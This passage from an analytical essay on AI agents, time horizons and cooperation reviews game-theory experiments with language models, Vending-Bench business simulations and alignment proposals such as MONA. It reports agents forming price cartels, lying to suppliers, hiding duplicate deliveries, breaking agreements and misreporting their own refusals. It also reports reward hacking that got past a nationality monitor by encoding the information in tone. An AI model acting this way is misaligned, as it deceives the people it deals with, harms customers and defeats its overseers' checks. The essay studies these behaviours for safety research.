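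On average, the reasoning models, which are meant to work through a problem before answering, helped 14 per cent of the time at δ = 0.1, 70 per cent at 0.5 and 85 per cent at 0.99. The chat models averaged 50, 63 and 87 per cent. The two groups are about equally cooperative when the future counts for a lot, and differ most at δ = 0.1, when helping isn't in a model's own interest. The reasoning models' increase of 71 percentage points is somewhat larger than the 61 that Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated for experienced human players with a regular partner over a similar change in δ.

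These averages are very uncertain. With only five runs, the standard error for Qwen at δ = 0.99 is 24 percentage points. The grouping is also debatable, because "Instruct" in the names of the Kimi and Qwen models usually marks a version tuned to follow instructions. DeepSeek-V3.1 allows a cleaner comparison, because the researchers tested the same model with its reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning reduced help from 27 per cent to zero at δ = 0.1, but made only a small difference in the other conditions.

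### What the gossip contributed

When the researchers replaced the messages with a 1 or 0 without explaining the digits, o4-mini's rate of help fell from 98 to 20 per cent. When they explained that 1 was a good report and 0 a bad one, the rate rose to 99 per cent. Messages in ordinary language need no such explanation, because the models learned from human writing what praise and blame usually lead to. The cooperation may therefore depend partly on human norms as well as on the payoffs in the prompt.

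Another difference is that only agents in the gossip games read that the message about them would be permanent and visible to everyone they might meet. This is part of what gossip means, but stating it also draws attention to reputation. Agents might have helped less if they had needed to notice for themselves that their reputation was at stake.

In another test, helpers reported on their own behaviour and could lie. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner always helped and always told the truth. Qwen never helped, and reported its refusals honestly only 36 per cent of the time. In one example, it argued that refusing in the first round was safe because neither agent had a history yet, and that it could claim to have helped. It predicted that the recipient would report the refusal truthfully, but still chose the certain saving of 1. This was short-sighted, because later partners would read the recipient's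 report before deciding whether to give Qwen 5.

Gossip also worked in a simple market with six sellers and six buyers. Sellers could save money by supplying poor goods, and buyers could post reviews. With DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner in every role, the share of high-quality goods rose from 11 per cent without reviews to 99 per cent with them.

### Does reasoning make models selfish?

In a 2025 study, Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models tended to free-ride in public goods games, leaving others to pay into the fund. They suggested that stronger reasoning makes models less cooperative.

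*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* tries to reconcile the two results by proposing that reasoning makes a model more sensitive to incentives, so it helps when a good reputation will benefit it and refuses when helping will bring no reward. The zeros in the table fit this explanation, since these models would have seemed entirely selfish if they had been tested only without gossip. But the study did not repeat the earlier public goods games with better incentives, so it has not shown that the free riders in those games would have changed their behaviour.

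In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) found another possible cause of selfish play. They tested five small open models in a 30-round prisoner's dilemma against programs with fixed strategies. Some strategies were generous and sustained mutual cooperation, while others were extortionate and exploited cooperative partners.

One of the reasoning models, Qwen3-8B, often treated each round as if it were the only one. Players earned 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got 0. Qwen calculated that if its opponent cooperated with probability p, cooperating would earn it 3p points on average and defecting 4p + 1. Since 4p + 1 is always larger, it defected. The algebra is correct, but it leaves out how a choice in this round affects later rounds.

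The researchers then added a one-sentence reminder to the prompt that the best choice for one round may not bring the highest total over the game, but left the rules and payoffs unchanged. Before the reminder, Qwen cooperated with generous programs 53 percentage points more often than with extortionate ones. Afterwards the gap was 80 points, and its cooperation with generous programs stayed high throughout the game. The reminder did not help Llama-3.1-8B, which has no separate reasoning stage.

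Qwen could evidently cooperate for a long-term gain but did not always consider it, so a longer horizon corrected at least part of the problem. However, the reminder was a strong hint, and the gap is an imperfect measure of good long-term play. A player that refuses to cooperate with an extortionate program usually ends up near mutual defection, earning about 1 point a round. A player trying only to maximise its own points could often earn more by giving in.

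Jung and colleagues also ran single-round games with strangers, in which reasoning models cooperated 60 per cent of the time when they had no information about the other player's reputation. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, reasoning models never helped strangers when there was no gossip. The two studies used different models, games and instructions. Describing an agent as self-interested and rational in the prompt may produce some of the selfishness that researchers then measure.

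### Fifteen rounds with the end hidden

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) had seven models play each other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in *SODE*. The models could exchange messages. Every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompts gave no information about when it would end. The models cooperated 94.5 per cent of the time in the first two rounds and 89.5 per cent in the last five.

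There was no endgame effect, as one would expect among players that don't know which round is last. With these payoffs, the grim strategy can support cooperation if the chance of another round is at least one half, so a maximiser could reasonably have cooperated throughout. But the researchers did not compare games with different expected lengths. Some of this cooperation may also have had nothing to do with future rounds, because one of the seven models was GPT-4o-mini, which helped strangers in the donation game even when it knew which round was last.

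The raw records show cooperation falling further, to 76 per cent, but this was largely due to a recording error. The researchers had limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, or pieces of text. In 1,498 of its 1,920 moves, Kimi K2 Thinking used them all on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer, which the software recorded as a defection. Any experiment that sets a tight limit and counts missing answers as defections could make reasoning models look selfish.

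### Are the models really calculating?

A model can behave like a maximiser without working anything out, perhaps because it recognises a textbook game and remembers the usual advice. Some of the explanations that models gave do contain real calculations. At δ = 0.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner wrote that helping was worth about 2 and refusing about −0.333. The first figure is correct for an agent that gives and receives help in alternate rounds:

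−1 + 5δ − δ² + 5δ³ − … = (5δ − 1) / (1 − δ²) = 2.

The second is what an agent would get if it refused once, then kept helping but never received help again. A maximiser in that position would stop helping and get 0. DeepSeek therefore compared helping with an option worse than its real alternative, but still reached the right decision.

Other evidence suggests that the models act from habit. Pechon-Elkins and Chun also tested a bluffing game, in which each player has a secret number and can claim a higher one, at the risk of being challenged. They predicted each AI model's later choices by assuming that it bluffs at its own fixed rate. This worked at least as well as every model of strategic calculation they tried.

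Changing the wording of that game also had a large effect on one model. GPT-4o-mini bluffed with a low number in 8 per cent of cases when the prompt presented the game as a story about claims and challenges, and in 67 per cent when it described the same rules formally. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed in about 59 per cent of cases with either wording. If δ and the payoffs stay the same, the wording should not change a calculating agent's behaviour. But each figure comes from only ten games, and the formal prompt also made the range of permitted claims more obvious.

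The donation game prompts encouraged the models to calculate. In most of them, the researchers explained how to check for an equilibrium and asked the model to justify its choice in those terms. When they removed this explanation, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini still helped every time at δ = 0.99, while Kimi's rate of helping fell from 73 to 46 per cent. But even in the shorter prompt, they asked whether deviating now would improve the agent's total payoff.

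A sharper test would use values of δ just above and just below the threshold of 0.2. A model that calculates the threshold should help above it but not below it, whereas one that associates a low discount factor with selfishness might not make that switch. Another test would keep δ at 0.5 and reduce b from 5 to 1.5. This raises the threshold to about 0.67, so a model that calculates it should stop helping.

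The models are also dated. OpenAI has retired GPT-4o-mini, and Google has deprecated Gemini 2.0 Flash, another of the seven models in the bluffing study. Pechon-Elkins and Chun ran their games in February 2026, and developers have since released far more capable models. If the pattern in DeepSeek and o4-mini holds, stronger models should follow the incentives more closely, and so cooperate more in some settings and less in others.

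All these language models read the payoffs in the prompt, and in the donation game they read δ as well. None of them had to estimate such values, whereas an agent that buys supplies for a firm would have to estimate what a supplier's goodwill is worth and how long the firm will need it.

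## How do AI agents told only to make money treat partners and rivals?

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simulation in which language models run a small business for a year, dealing with suppliers, customers and sometimes rivals.

### A year with a vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco. It searches the internet for suppliers, orders goods by email, sets prices and deals with customers who want refunds. It pays $2 a day for the location, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

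The model is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts, so goodwill is worth only the money it brings in before then. Suppliers bargain hard, and some try to cheat, for example by advertising one deal and delivering another. Even a reliable supplier can go out of business.

In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each has its own score. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the models in the July 2026 round knew their rivals were AI systems but not which ones, because all wrote under human names. They could also report each other to management, which never intervened.

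### Cartels and broken promises

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 organised an agreement that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later.

Its successor, Opus 4.8, fixed prices less and showed none of the lying found in the earlier models, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026). In one case, it considered whether anyone would report it for colluding, then agreed to fix prices and raised its main drink prices by about 34 per cent. When it turned down such offers, it seemed to be avoiding a penalty, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity. Hume's knave would reason like Opus 4.8 and collude whenever a penalty seemed unlikely enough.

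Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap at least this wide would turn up about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many messages to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but even allowing for that, it wrote about coordination more than twice as often.

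Fable 5 played five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and started every cartel. Opus 4.8 sometimes joined, but GPT-5.5 always refused. Fable 5 still finished last. In one run it called price fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a price agreement that it could pass off as "market stabilization".

Fable 5 also planned to become a competitor's wholesaler, to make the competitor dependent on it and dictate the competitor's prices. For a narrow maximiser, this is an investment in a relationship like any other. A dependent partner may even be worth more to it than an independent one, because a partner with no alternative has to accept worse terms.

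Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 played six Arena games in the July round. According to Inc. Russia, in one game Sol proposed that nobody sell water for less than $2.15 a bottle, which cost $1.50 wholesale. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched that price the next day. Sol then complained to the management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

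If the three models had shared the customers equally at $2.15, each would have earned about 22 cents per customer who came to buy water. By undercutting the others, Sol could earn 64 cents per customer for a day. If the others had then sold at the wholesale price for good, nobody would have earned anything more, and Sol would have done better to keep the agreement for any daily δ above about 0.66. If they had only matched Sol's new price and kept it there, Sol would have earned a third of a cent less per customer on each later day than under the agreement, and would have stayed ahead for about four months. Sol therefore had reason to cheat if it expected a mild response, or if it expected the others to cheat first.

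Over the six games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, reports that Opus 5 abandoned a deal with Kimi and didn't tell it for a week, while both of Kimi's rivals undercut its prices. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games. It also offered rivals wholesale discounts if they charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused.

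### September: no cartels, but lies to suppliers

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers six solo runs of each model and four Arena games between the models. None of them colluded. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and decided against it each time, a big change from Opus 5 two months earlier.

However, all three deceived suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or had clearly invented one, since models often misremember prices. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda. After its supplier refused to lower the price to $1.00, it told a new supplier that it was already paying $1.00. In another run, it reduced the prices it had paid by about 21% and presented the results as its previous supplier's price list. It also claimed to have dealt with that supplier for months,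 when it had been about three weeks.

GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 lied to both suppliers and rivals. It wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide the extra delivery when a supplier sent the same order twice by mistake.

Andon Labs has since started *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a benchmark in which agents run real businesses. In an early tally, the 15 businesses had made 12 sales in total and were all losing money. With so few customers, the benchmark can't yet show how the agents treat people they deal with regularly.

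### Did the liars earn more?

GPT-6 Astra was the most profitable model in the solo game, and it never lied. The next table shows some models' average final balances and what Andon Labs found about their honesty.

| Model | Average balance after a year alone | Dealings with suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied, kept goods it had not paid for |
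| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival quotes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Invented rival quotes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied, hid duplicate deliveries |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented prices and quotes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices |

Honest models have both the highest and lowest scores, so deception was neither necessary for a high score nor enough to produce one. But the table can't show whether lying helped the models that did it, because the models also differ in how well they choose stock, set prices and avoid fraud. For example, Opus 4.8 was more honest than Opus 4.7 and earned much less. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and often left its machine mostly empty, which probably explains more of the difference in earnings than its honesty does.

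Individual lies could succeed. The new supplier matched the false price of $1.00, so Opus 5.5 paid 35 cents less per can, or $350 less for a thousand cans. But an honest request might have got the same discount. To measure how much lying earns, researchers would need to run the same model many times with and without permission to lie, and compare the balances.

Refunds made little difference to the results. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, reports that Opus 5 refunded customers a total of $8.54 over the six July games, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. The difference is about $108 a game, which is small beside balances of several thousand dollars. In the spring, GPT-5.5 refunded every customer with a faulty item and Opus 4.7 refunded none, but GPT-5.5 earned more in the Arena.

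### A market with almost no reputation

In the simulation, a model's reputation seems to have little effect on its income. Andon Labs writes that Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option. A model that ignores a customer's complaint can therefore still win the next customer by charging one cent less than its rivals. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and carried no clear penalty.

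Suppliers could stop dealing with a model that lied to them, but in the published examples they accepted false quotes without checking. Reports to the management brought only an automatic reply. In the earlier formula for dealings with strangers, q is the chance that a future partner knows about an act and responds to it. For many of the things these models did, q was close to zero, so the models that cheated customers were following their incentives.

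Rivals met every day and could retaliate with price cuts, so Opus 5 should have had more reason to keep its word to them, yet it broke 11 agreements. Some of those breaches may have been profitable. But Sol broke only two agreements, paid far more in refunds and finished ahead, so a reputation for breaking deals gave Opus 5 no obvious advantage.

The published cases don't show the endgame effect that a fixed one-year run could also produce, with models less willing to protect a supplier's goodwill as the year goes on. Opus 5.5 told the lie about the $1.00 soda on day 6 and another lie on day 200, while Grok lied to a supplier on day 303. Opus 5 paid so few refunds over six simulated years that it had little room to become less generous at the end. But these are selected examples. A real test would compare how often a model lies or breaks promises in each month of many runs, ideally including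 some in which it doesn't know the last day.

The models' awareness of the simulation makes their behaviour harder to interpret. Fable 5 wrote that it could reasonably skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. A pure profit maximiser would treat real and simulated customers alike, since both affect its balance in the same way. An agent that cares about people might treat real customers much better, because it has no reason to care about simulated ones.

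TechFeed reports that in Anthropic's own tests, Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among the company's recent models. The two results are compatible if Opus 5 is honest in most settings but not when it has a profit target and no effective supervision. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, points out that people can usually tell a game from real life, but that nobody has shown that AI models can.

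### The shopkeeper that gave too much away

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs also put a version of Claude called Claudius in charge of a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with very different results. Its instructions, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) quotes in part, told it to make profits by selling popular products, a goal much like the one in the simulation.

Claudius lost money. It gave discounts indiscriminately, handed out free items, and let mischievous employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss. For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, added an AI manager called Seymour Cash, and gave Claudius better tools, including software to track customers and orders. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the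 number of refunds. By the end, the shop had mostly stopped making weekly losses, which Anthropic attributes partly to making Claudius check prices and delivery times before it answered customers.

Claudius's discounts were a poor way to win loyalty, because customers learned that they could get more by pressing harder. Some discounts might still make sense for a shop that sees the same colleagues every day. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful made them act like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

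So two agents with nearly the same stated goal can behave in opposite ways, one exploiting its customers and the other letting customers exploit it. A model's behaviour depends on its training as well as its instructions to maximise profit. The comparison doesn't show that models behave better with real people, because the shop used older models than the 2026 simulations. Customers could also joke with Claudius and put pressure on it, which may have brought out its eagerness to please.

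METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has described cases in which agents gave up their own chance at a task for the sake of a group. Individual maximisation does not easily explain this, because an agent that gives up its only chance may have no later rounds in which the others could return the favour. The agent may have treated the group's success as its own goal, in which case its utility was not narrow, or it may have followed habits of teamwork picked up in training, without calculating anything.

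### When cooperation harms outsiders

Economists call it collusion when some agents cooperate at the expense of others, as the vending machine cartels did. Suppose three sellers agree to raise prices, and each earns $10 more a day. Their customers pay more or go without, and lose $40 a day in total. Sellers and customers together are $10 a day worse off, but each seller still has reason to support the agreement if the others do.

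The same threats that sustain help in a repeated donation game can sustain a cartel, where the punishment is a price cut. When Opus 5 broke its promises to rivals, it was a bad partner, but customers could benefit from the lower prices. Competition authorities in many countries encourage this kind of disloyalty by reducing or cancelling the fine of the first cartel member to confess.

Pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without communicating with each other. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learning algorithms set the prices of competing products in a simulated market. The algorithms had only past prices and their own profits to learn from, and had no instruction to collude. With two sellers, profits typically rose 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to that of a perfect cartel.

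To find out why, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, and then both gradually returned to the high price. The algorithms had learned to punish and then forgive, much as win-stay-lose-shift does in the donation game. But they needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle on their strategies, which would take more than 2,000 years if a shop changed its prices once a day. Critics could therefore doubt that they would learn to collude in a real market.

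In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of agents built on GPT-4 set prices over 300 rounds. The instructions asked each agent to maximise its user's long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. The agents could not communicate, yet they soon charged well above the competitive price. Adding a short reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales lowered prices substantially, though they stayed above the competitive level. Without the reminder, agents wrote more about avoiding price wars.

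This complicates the case for a longer horizon. An agent that counted only today's profit would undercut its rival, and customers would pay less. One that looks further ahead has reason to keep prices high. A longer horizon can therefore lead an agent that still counts only its own profit to cooperate with its rival at everyone else's expense.

Agents can also collude by dividing a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models that could each sell several products came to specialise in different ones without being told to, which reduced competition. In July, Opus 5 openly proposed a similar arrangement, in which each rival would sell different types of product.

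The best evidence from a real market comes from petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that profit margins rose at stations that adopted the software, but only if they had competitors nearby. In areas with just two or three stations, margins rose only when all of them had adopted it. This suggests that the software weakened competition, because software that only helped stations predict demand should have raised margins at isolated stations too. The researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices, so they may have misclassified some stations.

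## What should designers of goal-directed systems do about horizons and cooperation?

A designer who wants an agent to cooperate can make it look further ahead, so that good relationships serve its goal. But a far-sighted agent also has more reason to join a cartel or seize power. Researchers have therefore proposed keeping the agent short-sighted while an overseer judges the long-term effects of its actions, training it to value cooperation for its own sake, or changing its surroundings so that cooperation serves whatever goal it has.

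### Giving an agent a future

Repeated dealings require memory as well as patience. Many AI agents start each conversation knowing nothing about the last one, and a partner often can't tell whether it is dealing with the same agent as before. Suppose two agents play grim trigger, but a refusal that the partner remembers in one round has only a probability p of still being remembered in the next. Once the partner forgets, help resumes. The condition for helping then changes from δ ≥ c/b to

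δp ≥ c/b.

With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.95, p has to be at least about 0.35. If the partner always forgets, no δ is high enough.

The agent also has to care about whoever receives the return. A language model can run as thousands of separate copies, called instances, and one that shuts down tonight cannot benefit from goodwill tomorrow. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) points out that an instance might value a payment to another instance as much as a payment to itself, or not at all. If it doesn't value payments to other instances, its horizon is short however long the model stays in service.

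The gossip experiment is the best evidence that a longer horizon can encourage cooperation, since reasoning models helped strangers far more often when δ was high and others kept track of their behaviour. In Vending-Bench, where customers did not keep track, models with a year ahead of them still ignored refund requests. Lengthening the horizon may therefore achieve little without adding memory and identity.

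The main objection to longer horizons is that they also make power more valuable, as in the earlier comparison of trade and seizure. An agent that expects years of supervision gains more by deceiving its supervisors early.

### Leaving the long run to an overseer

Reinforcement learning can teach an agent to collect reward in ways its designers never wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Some hacks take several steps, such as covering a sensor and then exploiting its failure. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (*MONA*), which aims to prevent these multi-step hacks by training the agent on one step at a time.

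An ordinary reinforcement learner looks for the act that maximises

r₁ + δr₂ + δ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the reward for this step, r₂ the reward for the next, and so on. A MONA agent maximises only

r₁ + a,

where a is an overseer's score for how useful the act looks for the future. The agent's own δ is zero, so its foresight comes from the overseer, who can be a person, a research team or another AI model.

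Suppose a favour loses the agent 1 now and brings it 0.3 in every later period. An overseer who applies a discount factor δ of 0.9 values the later returns at 2.7 and adds that to the agent's score, so the agent gets −1 + 2.7 = 1.7 for doing the favour. If the overseer sees no value in the friendship, the agent would get −1, so it refuses.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for writing correct tests and for passing them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, so that poor code could pass. The MONA model earned less of the measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

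In the second setting, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary learner got round the monitor by describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion, then using the tone to decide. When the researchers swapped nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance did not change, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

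The third setting is the most relevant to choosing a horizon. An agent on a small grid earned a reward of 1 for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected the block going in. The agent could score twice by pushing one block in front of the camera. It never learned this trick with a one-step horizon, but the trick became more likely as the horizon grew. When the researchers made the overseer's scores less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job at all. Even with very inaccurate scores, though, there was a horizon at which the agent did the job without learning the trick.

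The overseer has to reward a plan for how good it looks in advance, not for how it turns out. When the researchers based approval on what a fixed copy of the model later decided about the loan, the agent again learned to hide nationality in its tone. MONA also can't stop a hack that takes a single step, and an agent can still gain by impressing the overseer. The agent also won't learn a good strategy that the overseer can't recognise as good, such as AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which at first looked like a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues developed the method for future systems whose plans people may be unable to follow, and they don't recommend it for current ones.

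None of these experiments included partners, but Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control anything that happens after the current step. This implies that the agent has no reason of its own to protect a partner's goodwill, so the overseer has to decide which relationships deserve investment. The agent will neglect weak ties if the overseer gives no credit for vague future benefits, and if the overseer cares only about this quarter's profit, it will break promises whenever doing so helps this quarter. The agent's partners therefore have to trust the overseer, whom they may never meet.

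As a compromise, a designer could let the agent count a fixed number of steps and leave everything later to the overseer. The undiscounted favour makes up for its initial loss after four later periods, whereas seizure in the earlier example, with an initial loss of 10, takes more than 20 periods to overtake trade. An agent that counts ten periods would therefore do the favour and not seize. But if the agent grew stronger and the initial loss from seizure fell to 2, counting five periods would be enough for it to prefer seizure. The designer would have to know both break-even times and keep checking them. MONA also removes only the training incentive for long schemes, so an agent might still pursue one for some other reason.

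### Counting other people's payoffs

An agent that gives its partner's payoff enough weight will help even if δ is zero. In a 2017 study of learning agents in stag hunts, Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer found that making just one learner value its partner's reward increased the chance that the group reached mutual cooperation, which could also raise that learner's own long-run payoff.

An agent that gives its partner's payoff half the weight of its own is easier to exploit in the donation game. With b = 3 and c = 1, it will keep helping a partner that never helps back, because each act of help gives it a net utility of 0.5. Its owner loses 1 each time. To avoid exploitation, the agent needs a rule about whom to help, much like the one Gauthier's constrained maximiser follows.

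The designer also has to decide whose payoffs count. In the earlier cartel example, three sellers gained $10 a day each and their customers lost $40. A seller that cared about its customers but not its rivals would refuse to join if it gave the customers' losses a weight above 0.25. If it also valued its rivals' profits as much as its own, it would count the gain as $30 and refuse only if that weight were above 0.75. Teaching agents to care about their partners can therefore make them worse for everyone else.

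In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea that an AI should maximise anyone's preferences, whether one user's or everybody's combined. They propose that it follow norms suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those norms. A purchasing agent under such norms could bargain hard but could not invent a quote from a rival supplier, even if the lie would save its owner money and nobody would find out. But somebody has to settle the norms for each role, and an agent that still maximises profit may try to get round them.

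### Valuing cooperation for its own sake

The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* goes further and argues that rational AI systems should not have goals at all. The essay draws on virtue ethics, which judges conduct by traits such as honesty and kindness. Its central formula is "promote x x-ingly", so an agent that follows it would promote honesty only in honest ways. It would not tell one lie to prevent two, as an agent that maximised the total amount of honesty in the world would.

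The essay's main example is mathematics. Drawing on an account by the mathematician Terence Tao, it describes good mathematics as work that tends to lead to more good mathematics. Doing mathematics well is both the means and the end, so a mathematician doesn't first choose a goal and then treat proofs as a means to it. Friendship is similar, since friends talk openly partly to become closer, and talking openly is also much of the friendship itself.

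This would make an agent a better partner than the knave, because it would not look for exceptions. The essay also claims that such virtues can withstand further training, as long as kind acts reliably lead to more kindness. That condition may not hold in a market like the one in Vending-Bench, where customers nearly always buy the cheapest drink however the seller has treated them. The argument is philosophical and has yet to be tested by experiment. The essay also acknowledges, but does not resolve, the problem that an AI devoted to supporting some people might harm others on their behalf.

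In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that most people follow norms without calculating because the human brain rewards them when someone they admire approves of them, and also when they imagine that approval. They therefore take pride in following norms even when nobody is watching. He thinks this holds for about 99 per cent of people, and that institutions would collapse without it.

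Byrnes also thinks this reward explains how people carry out long plans. An 18-year-old who wants to be a doctor in 15 years has never experienced the reward of becoming one, so she can't have learned to sign up for chemistry through a high δ. On his account, she signs up because she feels proud of the plan now. This resembles MONA, which also uses immediate approval in place of distant results, except that in people the overseer is internal.

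Copying this in a machine is difficult. Byrnes imagines a designer who secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows a rule. He expects the robot to learn to want to be seen following rules, rather than to want to follow them. To avoid this, the reward would have to respond to the robot's thoughts and plans as well as its behaviour, and he says nobody yet knows how to build that. Language models show some of the same tendencies because they learned from people, but researchers disagree about whether these will last as the models become more capable.

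The mechanism can go wrong even in people. A commenter on the post described replacing the imagined person whose approval mattered to them with a fictional character they had chosen. They then began to feel proud of selfish acts and stopped grieving for relatives who died. An AI that could choose its own imagined judge might do something similar.

### Practising with other learners

Agents can also learn to cooperate by training with partners that are learning too. An agent that always plays against the same fixed program learns whatever exploits that program best, but exploiting a partner that is learning changes how that partner will treat it later.

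In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues trained agents to consider how their moves would affect what the other agent learned. Two such agents learned to play tit-for-tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary learners tended to defect. Alexander Meulemans and colleagues (2025) found a more practical way to train such agents and got cooperation in harder games too.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) removes the need for built-in assumptions about how the other agent learns. The researchers trained agents against a wide variety of partners, so each agent had to work out during play what kind of partner it had and adapt. An agent that adapts is open to extortion, because a partner can teach it that giving in is its best option. When two adaptable agents tried to extort each other, the mutual pressure led them to cooperate.

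These agents still maximise their own reward, and they cooperate because their partners can respond. An agent trained this way may therefore exploit a customer who can't adapt or retaliate, so the method does little for the people who most need protection.

### Do trained dispositions last?

The best recent evidence on how well a trained character carries over concerns attitudes to risk rather than cooperation. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of a cautious character, with sentences such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They trained four open models to behave as though the description were always in their prompt. The character should prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100, but a 75 per cent chance of $600 to a certain $5.

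The researchers then changed the form of the choices, for example by hiding them inside a larger task or replacing percentages with words like "likely". The best character-trained versions of two Qwen models made the intended choice in 90 and 95 per cent of cases on average, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained directly on the standard form of the question. On two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better, and the larger character-trained model was too cautious when a gamble was only slightly worth taking. Descriptions of what the agent is like generally worked better than instructions for specific situations.

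As a side effect, character training made all four models more likely to prefer near-term rewards. A designer who trains an agent to be cautious may therefore accidentally shorten its horizon and weaken its reasons to invest in partners.

A disposition that carries over to a new kind of question can still fail under further training. If an agent earns more whenever it breaks a promise, each round of training for profit pushes it a little further towards breaking promises. An accident in the loan experiment suggests how a model might keep a polite habit while losing the fairness it was supposed to express. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues mistakenly reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention it, probably because it was already reluctant to before this training, but it went on using nationality in secret.

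This is why I would not rely on character alone. A disposition is much safer if the agent's surroundings also reward acting on it.

### Names and records for agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose rules for markets in which AI agents trade with each other. Each agent would have a lasting digital identifier that it could take from one platform to another. After a successful sale, a marketplace could give the seller a signed certificate, which later buyers could check for themselves. Regulators could expel agents that cheat from the network or withdraw their certificates, and could even ban trade with unregistered agents.

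Lasting names and certificates would raise q, the chance that a future partner knows about a refusal and acts on it. They would also make it harder to escape a bad record by starting over under a new name. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different human, to stop one person from claiming resources under many names.

When AI assistants negotiate, the more capable one tends to win a better deal for its user. To address this, Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same budget of a special currency that their agents could use to bid for shared resources such as computing time. Ideally, no user would then prefer another's purchases and leftover currency to their own. But a more capable agent may still bid more cleverly, and people without an agent would be left out.

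These designs still need testing. In the eBay experiments, buyers seemed to ignore complaints that they had to open another page to read, which suggests one likely weakness. A certificate of successful deals also records only whether the two sides were satisfied, so members of a cartel could give each other perfect references.

### The right to make a contract

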